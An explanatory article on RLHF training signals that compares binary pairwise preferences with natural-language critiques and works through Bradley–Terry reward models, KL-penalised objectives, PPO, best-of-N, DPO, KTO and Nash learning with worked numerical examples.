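# Binary human preferences as the standard training signal in RLHF, and how they compare with natural-language feedback

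## What binary preferences and natural-language feedback are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it where good work is hard to define by rule but fairly easy to recognise, as with a helpful answer or a fair summary. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and the other large developers of language models adopted it too. Usually, people are repeatedly shown two outputs and choose the better one. Each choice is called a binary preference, or pairwise comparison. In natural-language feedback, also called a critique, a person writes what is right or wrong with an output, and often how to improve it. This takes more thought and typing than a comparison, which takes one click, and researchers disagree about whether the extra effort produces a better model.

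### One forum post, three tasks

Take an invented post on an advice forum. The poster's flatmate is moving out with three weeks' notice. Both names are on the lease until August, and the poster cannot cover the rent alone. The landlord will accept a replacement tenant. Does the flatmate owe her share until one turns up? A language model has written two summaries:

- Summary A: "My flatmate is leaving early and I can't cover the rent alone. Does she have to keep paying until I find someone?"
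- Summary B: "My flatmate and I share a lease and she has decided to move out. What should I do?"

An annotator, someone who judges model outputs for pay, reads the post and picks A. She then reads a third summary, C: "Flatmate leaving with three weeks' notice and the landlord refuses to take a replacement. Does she still owe rent?" She comments: "The landlord has agreed to a replacement, so 'refuses' is wrong." Finally, she writes the summary she would have preferred: "Flatmate is leaving with three weeks' notice, but we're both on the lease until August. Landlord will accept a replacement. Does she owe her share until I find one?"

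Scheurer, Campos and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). A model wrote three summaries of each of several thousand Reddit posts. One annotator per post compared two summaries, criticised the third and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The critique had to address the summary's single most important shortcoming, in the annotator's own words.

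The trainer learns only that the annotator preferred A to B. The annotator knows why she chose A (it keeps the poster's question, which B drops) and roughly how much better it is, but none of that reaches the training data. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists both the degree of a preference and the reasons for it as missing from comparisons. The trainer also doesn't learn whether A is any good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. If A and B had both misreported the landlord, the annotator would still have picked one, and the record would look the same.

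The critique of C identifies the fault and largely explains how to fix it. But the common training procedures need either a number to maximise or a text to imitate, and a critique is neither, so the trainer has to convert it into one or the other. One way is to have a model rewrite C using the critique. This rewrite is called a refinement, and imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) trains models on refinements.

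The trainer can have the model imitate the ideal summary without converting it first. But the summary includes no judgment of A, B or C, so it provides no direct evidence about which of the model's existing tendencies to correct.

### Policies, rewards and reference models

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another, the output. It assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. In reinforcement learning, this probability distribution is called the *policy*, a word also used for the model itself. Given the forum post, the policy might make A slightly more probable than B and a string of gibberish very improbable. Training the policy means changing those probabilities.

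*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, the trainer supplies finished texts and adjusts the model to make them more probable. The annotator's ideal summary could be used directly as one of these texts.

A *reward*, or *scalar reward*, is a single number that scores an action or an output. In classic reinforcement learning, a rule supplies this number. Lambert's example is a thermostat that receives 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write a comparable rule for summaries of posts about flatmates, and paying a person to score every output that the policy produces during training would cost far too much. RLHF trainers therefore use a limited set of human judgements to train a second model, called a *reward model* and usually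 itself a language model, to score new outputs. Given the post and a summary, it might return 1.3 for summary A and 0.4 for summary B. When the judgements are comparisons, only the difference between the two scores is meaningful, because of an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model.

The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained only to maximise its score can go wrong in odd ways. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the policy may even stop writing grammatical text. The standard precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, called the *reference model*, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the drift. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour outputs that the reference model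 would rarely produce. The trainer chooses the weight of the penalty. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system with three parts: human preferences, a reward model trained on them, and a policy trained to increase the learned reward while staying close to the reference model. For language models, Lambert adds supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, because a model trained only on general text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert also treats RLHF as only one component of today's post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after training it on general text. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass, supplies the reward and no human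 judges the output.

### Six kinds of feedback

The annotator performed three tasks, but she could have responded to the same post in other ways. Six kinds of feedback come up repeatedly in this literature.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | On the forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Says which of two outputs for the same prompt is better | "A is better than B" |
| Good/bad label | Judges one output, with no second output beside it | Thumbs down for C |
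| Numerical rating | Scores one output on a scale | C gets 2 out of 5 |
| Demonstration | Writes a good output from scratch | The ideal summary |
| Correction | Edits an output to repair it | Changes "refuses" to "agrees" in C |
| Critique | Writes what is wrong or right with an output | "The landlord has agreed to a replacement" |

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort feedback partly by what the person giving it intends. People use comparisons, labels and ratings to evaluate behavior, and demonstrations and corrections to instruct. Natural-language feedback is harder to classify. In the paper's running example of a household robot, an owner who says she disliked the way the robot cleaned is evaluating it. If she tells it to use a different cleaner, she is instructing it, and if she says that wooden surfaces always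 need a special cleaner, she is describing the task in general. A trainer would want to use each of these remarks differently.

A single project can collect several kinds of feedback at once. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had people talk to chatbots, some of which could search the internet, and mark each reply satisfactory or not. When a reply was unsatisfactory, the person wrote what was wrong, chose where the fault lay (the search query, the use of the results, or something else) and often supplied a correction, which could be a better query, the relevant passage or a better reply. The full dataset contains more than 210,000 utterances by people and bots.

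Trainers also convert one kind of feedback into another, so the model may not be trained on what the person originally gave. Lambert describes early work in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers trained the reward model only on which output the annotator preferred. Trainers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated output for a prompt with a lower-rated one. A correction yields a comparison with almost no extra work, since the edited text is presumably better than the original.

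### Two meanings of "binary feedback"

Researchers use the phrase "binary feedback" for both of the first two rows of the table, often without saying which they mean.

Some papers use "binary feedback" to mean the outcome of a pairwise comparison. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) defines it as a value of 0 or 1 that records which of two responses to a prompt is preferable, and calls this the canonical setup. It contrasts binary feedback with graded answers such as "slightly better", as does *When Less Is More* (2025). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts "binary human feedback" with critiques, and its binary data are also preferences between outputs.

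Others use "binary" to mean a good/bad label on one output. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) distinguish "binary feedback", which labels response A as good or bad, from "pairwise preferences", which rank A above B, and note that pairwise preferences are more common in practice. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses the term for a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) class binary feedback with numerical scores, as a judgement of a single target.

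The difference affects both how people collect the data and what the data mean. A comparison needs two outputs for one prompt, so someone has to show both to the same person. A label needs only one output, and an app can gather labels from ordinary users with a pair of buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses data of this kind, in which the liked and disliked responses come from separate, unrelated conversations. Such labels are convenient to collect, but they can reflect things other than the quality of the response. A thumbs down for C might depend on how muddled the post was, whereas the choice between A and B cannot, because both summarise the same post.

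Comparisons are easy to turn into labels, but doing so adds a judgment the annotator never made. Scheurer and colleagues had annotators choose between two summaries, then trained the reward model to answer whether a given summary was excellent, with "Yes" as the right answer for every preferred summary and "No" for every other. For the forum post, this method would record A as excellent and B as not, although the annotator said only that A was better. The method can still work well, and Scheurer and colleagues found that it gave them more accurate reward models than the usual one did. In their work, then, annotators give "binary feedback" as a comparison, but the reward model is trained on it as a good/bad label.

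### Baselines and the standard method

A *baseline* is whatever an experimenter measures a new method against. Suppose judges prefer a newly trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 40 cases out of 100. The model's win rate is 40%, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the win rate was already 39% before the training, the new method barely helped, whereas a rise from 20% would be a large improvement. And if an older, cheaper method also reaches 40%, there may be no reason to switch to the new one.

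Experimenters therefore tend to use several baselines. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study how to train a model when expert judgements are scarce, using a strong language model in place of the expert. They estimate the best achievable performance by training on the expert's own scores, without limiting how many they use. For a baseline without expert help, they train on the scores of a much weaker grader. They then report how much of the gap between the starting model and the best case each method recovers.

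Training on comparisons is the obvious baseline for a method that trains on critiques. Scheurer and colleagues describe theirs as "binary feedback as a baseline, the standard approach for learning from feedback". The judgements they collected are standard, but the way they used them is less so. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes 64 summaries and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They chose it because it is simpler than full RLHF and often competitive with it. That is reasonable, but beating this baseline does not show that a critique method beats RLHF.

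The phrase still describes the field accurately. Metz and colleagues observe that pairwise preferences are now so common that people often take RLHF to mean reinforcement learning from human *preferences*, and Lambert still calls them the default in the November 2026 edition. A method can become the default because it works best, or because it is cheap and everyone already has the tools for it.

Researchers take three positions on whether to keep binary preferences. Some would keep them, arguing that people compare two outputs more easily and reliably than they score one, and that trainers have well-tested ways of using the result. Ye and Benton favour critiques, arguing that text gives richer supervision than a preference pair or a scalar reward, so a trainer should need fewer judgements from the expert. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) argues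 for combining the two. Comparisons, on this view, are easy to give but limited, and language is rich but often vague, so people should pick the better of two outputs and add a written reason. On the forum post, the annotator would choose A and note that B leaves out the question about the rent.

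## How a model is trained from pairwise comparisons

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a way to turn choices into scores so that he could measure things like attitudes and values, which have no physical unit. He had people compare items two at a time. He assumed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies around a fixed average, and that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The further apart two items' averages are, the more often people choose the item with the higher average, so the share of choices each item receives can be used to estimate the distance between them.

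In Thurstone's version, the impressions follow a normal distribution. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that RLHF uses, which replaces the normal curve with the logistic function. This gives almost the same probabilities with simpler algebra. Ernst Zermelo had used an equivalent model in the 1920s to rank chess players, and Elo ratings have the same form. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from Thurstone's approach by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each item's score and choosing the item with the larger total.

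For two outputs A and B of the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores summary A of the flatmate post at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4. Then σ(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 69% of the time, which is equivalent to a gap of about 139 Elo points in chess.

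### Fitting the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction. The trainer takes the language model after supervised fine-tuning and adds a final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the dataset, this network scores both outputs, and the trainer computes a loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

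The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.69, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, when she picks A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, when she picks B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons, which amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The adjustment is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. The size of the loss's slope equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.69, A's score gets an upward push of 0.31 when the annotator picks A and a downward push of 0.69 when she picks B. Over many annotators, the pushes balance when the predicted split matches the real one, so if 69 people in 100 choose A, the best score difference is 0.8.

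This is how a reward model can learn strengths of preference from data that contain only choices. Few datasets have 100 judgements of the same pair, so the network has to generalise from similar cases. The learned difference in reward is also ambiguous. A difference of 0.8 could mean that everyone mildly prefers A, or that 69% of people are certain about A and the other 31% are certain about B.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and the same two losses as 1.2 and 0.4, so there is no way to tell from the data whether a constant has been added to every score. The constant may even vary between prompts, because annotators never compare summaries of different posts. Trainers usually fix it by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention shifting the scores so that they average zero, and Zeng and colleagues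 note that fixing the score of one reference output makes the rest unique.

The choice of pairs matters too. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the number of comparisons a trainer needs depends on the margin, or how far apart the scores are, and on connectivity, since chains of comparisons have to link the outputs. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, their choices provide no direct evidence on whether A beats C.

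### Reward minus a penalty for drift

With a reward model in hand, the trainer wants a policy that scores well without moving far from the reference model. The standard objective is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The trainer chooses β, the weight on the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. A policy identical to the reference model gets an average reward of 0.7 with no KL penalty. A policy that always produces the third output gets a reward of 2, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, which leaves 0.39 after the penalty. The best policy is between these two.

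To find it, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. At the optimum no such move helps, which requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every output y, where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Rearranging gives:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar short proof. In the example, the three outputs get weights of 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.79, gives the middle row of this table.

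| β | First output (reward 0) | Second output (reward 1) | Third output (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

At β = 1, the average reward is 1.35 and the KL divergence is 0.32, so the reward minus the KL penalty is 1.03, which is higher than both 0.7 and 0.39. The policy barely changes when β is high and almost always produces the top-scoring output when β is low.

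Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights in the formula by the same factor, which Z cancels, so the arbitrary constant in the reward model has no effect here. Because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, an output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and the objective can only reweight outputs the reference model could already produce.

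### Policy-gradient training with PPO

Nobody can compute Z for a real prompt because it is a sum over every possible text. The trainer also cannot improve an output by small continuous changes, because text consists of separate tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the solution by trial and error, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. Each round has four main steps.

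1. The current policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each output, and the trainer subtracts β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If the third output above scores 2 and the policy now produces it twice as often as the reference model does, its net reward at β = 1 is 2 − ln 2, or 1.31. Averaged over many outputs, the amount subtracted is β times the KL divergence.
3. Another network estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The surplus over that estimate is the *advantage*.
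4. The trainer makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

The samples come from the policy before the update, so a large step would make them unrepresentative of the updated policy. PPO limits the step by "clipping". Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective.

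The procedure takes a lot of compute because it keeps several large networks running and generates new text throughout. It is also sensitive to its settings, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) lists β, the clipping range and the learning rate among those that need careful tuning. The reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those it was trained on, and a policy optimised against it for long enough will produce outputs that it scores too highly.

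### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which Scheurer and colleagues used as their baseline with N = 64, leaves the policy itself alone. It still changes the distribution of outputs that users get, so it also has a KL divergence from the reference model. The usual formula is:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The formula comes from replacing each output's score with its rank, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary sample's rank is uniformly distributed over that range, while the rank of the best of N has density N·u^(N−1) at u. The KL divergence between these two distributions is the expression above.

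But the argument assumes that the N samples are all different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, and lists Scheurer and colleagues among the many who had treated it as an equality. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-64 almost always returns the good one, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large N gets. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the samples rarely repeat, which is plausible for a 48-token summary but much less so for a yes-or-no answer.

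Beirami and colleagues also put an upper bound of N/(N + 1) on the win rate of best-of-N against a single ordinary sample. The single sample wins only if it is the best of all N + 1, which has probability 1/(N + 1), ignoring ties. For N = 64 the bound is 98.5%. This is a win rate according to the reward model, and people may well disagree with it. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N gave as good a trade-off between win rate and KL as reinforcement learning, or a better one, so it's a serious baseline. However, each answer takes N times as much computation to generate.

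### DPO: training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy, solved for the reward instead:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

So any policy can be read as a reward function: it is the best policy for the rewards that this equation assigns. Z still can't be computed. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels:

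P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

In the three-output example, the third output's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.53 and the first's fell from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.97 for the third output and −1.03 for the first. These differ by 2, which is the gap between the two outputs' rewards that produced the policy.

The trainer now minimises the same loss as for a reward model, −ln of the probability of the annotator's choice, but adjusts the policy itself. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every implied reward is zero and the loss on each pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model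 could degenerate.

The DPO paper tested the method on models of up to six billion parameters, which is small today. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, while PPO did so about 57% of the time. People comparing the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The dialogue test is less informative because the only PPO-trained model available, taken from a public source, did no better than Pythia-2.8B, the base model of the DPO-trained model. The paper used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO instead, and DPO roughly matched it. DPO's practical advantage is clearer, because it needs only an ordinary supervised training run on a fixed dataset, with no sampling.

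### Where DPO departs from RLHF

The two methods have the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution over outputs. A real network can't, because changing the probability of one output changes the probabilities of others.

Gopalan and colleagues show how DPO can lower the average reward, using an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with a third of its probability on each and has one adjustable parameter, which makes the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Nearly all of the data compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first, so DPO makes it more likely, and the second response, the best of the three, becomes less likely. If β is 10 and the other comparisons are negligible, the probabilities end up at about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Two-stage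 RLHF with the true rewards would instead make the second response more likely. The drop is small, but it happens even with unlimited, error-free data, and a different mix of pairs would give a different result. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss and beat DPO in their tests on language models.

A second problem is that the DPO loss depends only on how probable the chosen output is relative to the rejected one. Suppose the chosen output falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The loss improves, although the policy now produces the preferred output half as often. The lost probability moves to other outputs, possibly ones that nobody has compared. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with three possible outputs: one chosen, one rejected, and a third that the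 reference model never produces. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 respectively minimises the DPO loss, because the rejected output has zero probability. PPO would avoid this policy because its KL penalty applies to the outputs the policy produces, and the penalty is infinite if the policy produces an output that the reference model never does.

DPO also usually trains on an earlier model's outputs, while PPO gets judgements of the current policy's outputs. Iterative DPO narrows this difference. In each round, the policy generates several new responses to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and worst, and the trainer runs DPO on those pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that this consistently beats DPO on a fixed dataset. However, iterative DPO requires a separate preference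 model and repeated sampling, which DPO was designed to avoid.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF, DPO or an online version of DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the truth. They also construct a case where RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO because the true reward is sparse, meaning that few of the available features matter. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the reward model and replace only PPO. Their method scores a short list of candidate outputs, computes the ideal probabilities over that list with the exponential formula, and trains the policy to match them. With a 410-million-parameter model, it ranked 56% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52% for DPO. Both figures are close to chance, so the experiment demonstrates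 the method but isn't reliable evidence that it outperforms DPO.

### KTO: the same idea with good/bad labels

DPO needs two outputs for each prompt, while KTO needs only one output and a good/bad label. Ethayarajh and colleagues named KTO after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and based it on their prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to changes the further they get from it.

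KTO keeps DPO's implied reward, ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A comparison sets that reward against the rejected output's, but a lone label has nothing to be set against, so KTO uses a reference point z, the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. The value of an output is:

- σ(β(reward − z)) if its label is good
- σ(β(z − reward)) if its label is bad

Training maximises the average value, with adjustable weights on good and bad examples. If the policy makes a good output more probable through a change that shifts its behaviour everywhere, z also rises and the value barely improves. To raise the value substantially, the policy has to learn what distinguishes good outputs from the rest. Computing z exactly would require slow sampling, so the trainer estimates it by pairing prompts with outputs from other prompts in the same batch.

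Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is surprising because splitting the pairs discards the information about which outputs were paired. To test whether KTO was still benefiting from the hidden pairs, they also trained it on just one output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model beat the supervised fine-tuning targets 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO on the full data. The margins of error were near four points, so this is better evidence that KTO matched DPO than that it beat it.

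Part of their explanation is that KTO ignores examples whose implied reward is already extreme. A "good" label on an output that the policy has learned to avoid may be a mistake, and KTO hardly changes the policy in response. However, KTO can also ignore examples that are correct but difficult.

### When one score per output is not enough

PPO, best-of-N and DPO all assume that each output has one score and that preferences follow from the scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF-style methods in general as compressing the comparisons into a single scalar score, then tilting the reference distribution towards outputs with higher scores.

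One consequence is that the model can't represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer D to E, E to F and F to D, the scores would have to satisfy r(D) > r(E) > r(F) > r(D), which is impossible. The model also restricts preferences that contain no cycle. If D beats E 69% of the time and E beats F 69% of the time, the two score differences of 0.8 add up to 1.6, so the model must predict that D beats F 83% of the time. Real annotators' preferences don't have to fit either restriction.

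Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, describe two ordinary ways for cycles to arise. One is when an annotator judges by several criteria. Suppose that, from best to worst, three summaries rank D, E, F on accuracy; E, F, D on brevity; and F, D, E on tone. An annotator who picks the summary that is better on two of the three criteria will prefer D to E, E to F and F to D. Cycles can also arise when the preferences of several annotators are combined. If three annotators each hold one of these rankings, majority voting produces the same cycle, even though each annotator is consistent. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when everyone has a strict ranking, scores that agree with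 every majority exist if and only if there is no such cycle.

It is less clear how common cycles are. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have long argued over whether individual people have cyclic preferences at all. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured violations of transitivity in language models judging long answers and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are older models, and people may behave differently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles can appear when a model switches between several orderings that are each coherent, so even the models may be less inconsistent than these rates suggest.

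A trainer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to data like these, and the training will run without errors. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If people prefer D to E, E to F, and F to D, each two times in three, and all three pairs are equally common, the closest model gives every summary the same score. The reward model then predicts no preference within any pair, although people have a clear preference in each. If the data include very few comparisons of D with F, the fitted scores put D above E and E above F, and the model predicts that D beats F about 80% of the time, although people actually choose F two times in three.

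Disagreement can mislead the fit without any cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank outputs as the Borda count does, a voting rule that rewards a high average placing. Suppose three annotators rank the summaries D, E, F and two rank them E, F, D. D wins a majority against each rival, three votes to two. But E beats F unanimously, so E has the better average, and with equal numbers of each comparison it gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that people choose E over D about 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. (The same paper also cites a result that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.)

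*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares reward learning to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests that nobody explicitly chose. DPO has the same problem because it changes where the scores are stored but still combines people's views in the same way. More comparisons of the same kind may not fix this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of annotator behind them, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary.

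Many developers still use Bradley–Terry as an approximation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset whose builders look for clusters of contradictory labels, check them against human-verified examples, and correct or down-weight the labels they judge to be wrong. This makes sense if the contradictions are mistakes, but it hides any that reflect real disagreement.

### Training without a scalar score

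Instead of scoring outputs individually, Munos and colleagues train a *preference model*, which takes two outputs together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences. It should also depend less on which outputs were in the training data, because a reward model's score for an output is in effect a comparison with the other outputs it was trained on.

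"Maximise the reward" then needs a replacement, since in a cycle every output loses to something. Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose worst win rate against any rival policy is as high as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximises, over all policies, the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a two-player game where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and the approach is called Nash learning from human feedback. For the symmetrical cycle of D, E and F, the equilibrium is to produce each a third of the time. Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three types of annotator in nearly equal numbers. A model that maximises a fitted reward always produces the same output, and a tiny change in the mix of annotators changes which one, while the equilibrium stays close to a third each.

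A language model is trained toward the equilibrium on pairs of responses, one sampled from the current policy and the other from a blend of the current and initial policies. The preference model's output for each pair is the reward. The equilibrium guarantees only that no other policy would be preferred to it on average. An individual user still receives one randomly sampled response, which may be the one that user likes least.

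A preference model is slower to use than a reward model, because ranking K outputs requires comparing every pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a compromise, the general preference model (GPM), in which the network gives each output a short list of numbers instead of a single number. A fixed formula combines two outputs' lists into a preference score, whose sign flips if the outputs are swapped. The network processes each output only once, and the lists can still represent cyclic preferences.

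Nash learning treats each response as a single decision. Colaço Carr and colleagues extend it to tasks with many steps, or no fixed end, which they call *Markov decision contests*. People's preferences apply to situation-action pairs, and a policy is optimal if, averaged over time, no other policy is preferred to it. The researchers prove that, under a standard technical condition, some optimal policy needs no memory of past steps and a computer can find it exactly in polynomial time, as with ordinary rewards. This holds even though the number of fixed policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. For large problems they provide an approximate algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, whose error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. They tested a neural-network version of it on 13 contests.

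## The case for comparisons as the standard method

Researchers who favour pairwise comparisons give four main reasons. People can recognise good work that they could not produce. They can compare two outputs more easily and consistently than they can score either one. A reward model trained on their choices can score any number of new outputs without further human help. Because the policy learns from judgements instead of copying examples, it can become better at the task than the people who train it.

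Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2017 and 2022. The models they used are weak by today's standards, so the results are now useful mainly as a history of how comparisons became the standard method, but they also test each of the four reasons in some way.

### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that a person can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate or define by a formula. One was a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. Steering the robot through a backflip by hand is hard, and so is writing a reward function for one, but anyone can tell which of two video clips looks more like a backflip.

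The judge watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A reward model learned from these answers while the agent trained on the model's scores, and new clips came from the agent's latest behaviour. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour.

To measure how well the method worked, the researchers also used tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Seven Atari games proved harder: with 5,500 human comparisons, the agent improved on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. It never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are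 confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human judges provided a better training signal than the game's own score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

An agent like this needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, but Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements on less than 1% of its interactions. Contractors answered a typical question in three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For Atari, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so human feedback was no longer the overwhelming expense.

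But the reward model needed fresh comparisons to stay useful. When the researchers collected all the comparisons from simulated judges at the start of training, the agent did badly. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether comparisons could improve an agent beyond what it learned by imitation. Their agents first copied a human player in nine Atari games, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by choosing whichever clip had earned more points. Adding comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and the agents outplayed humans in Pong and Enduro. Perfect imitation can only equal the person imitated, so this supports the claim that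 a model can surpass its teachers. The Enduro result is less impressive because the human player had done rather poorly at that game.

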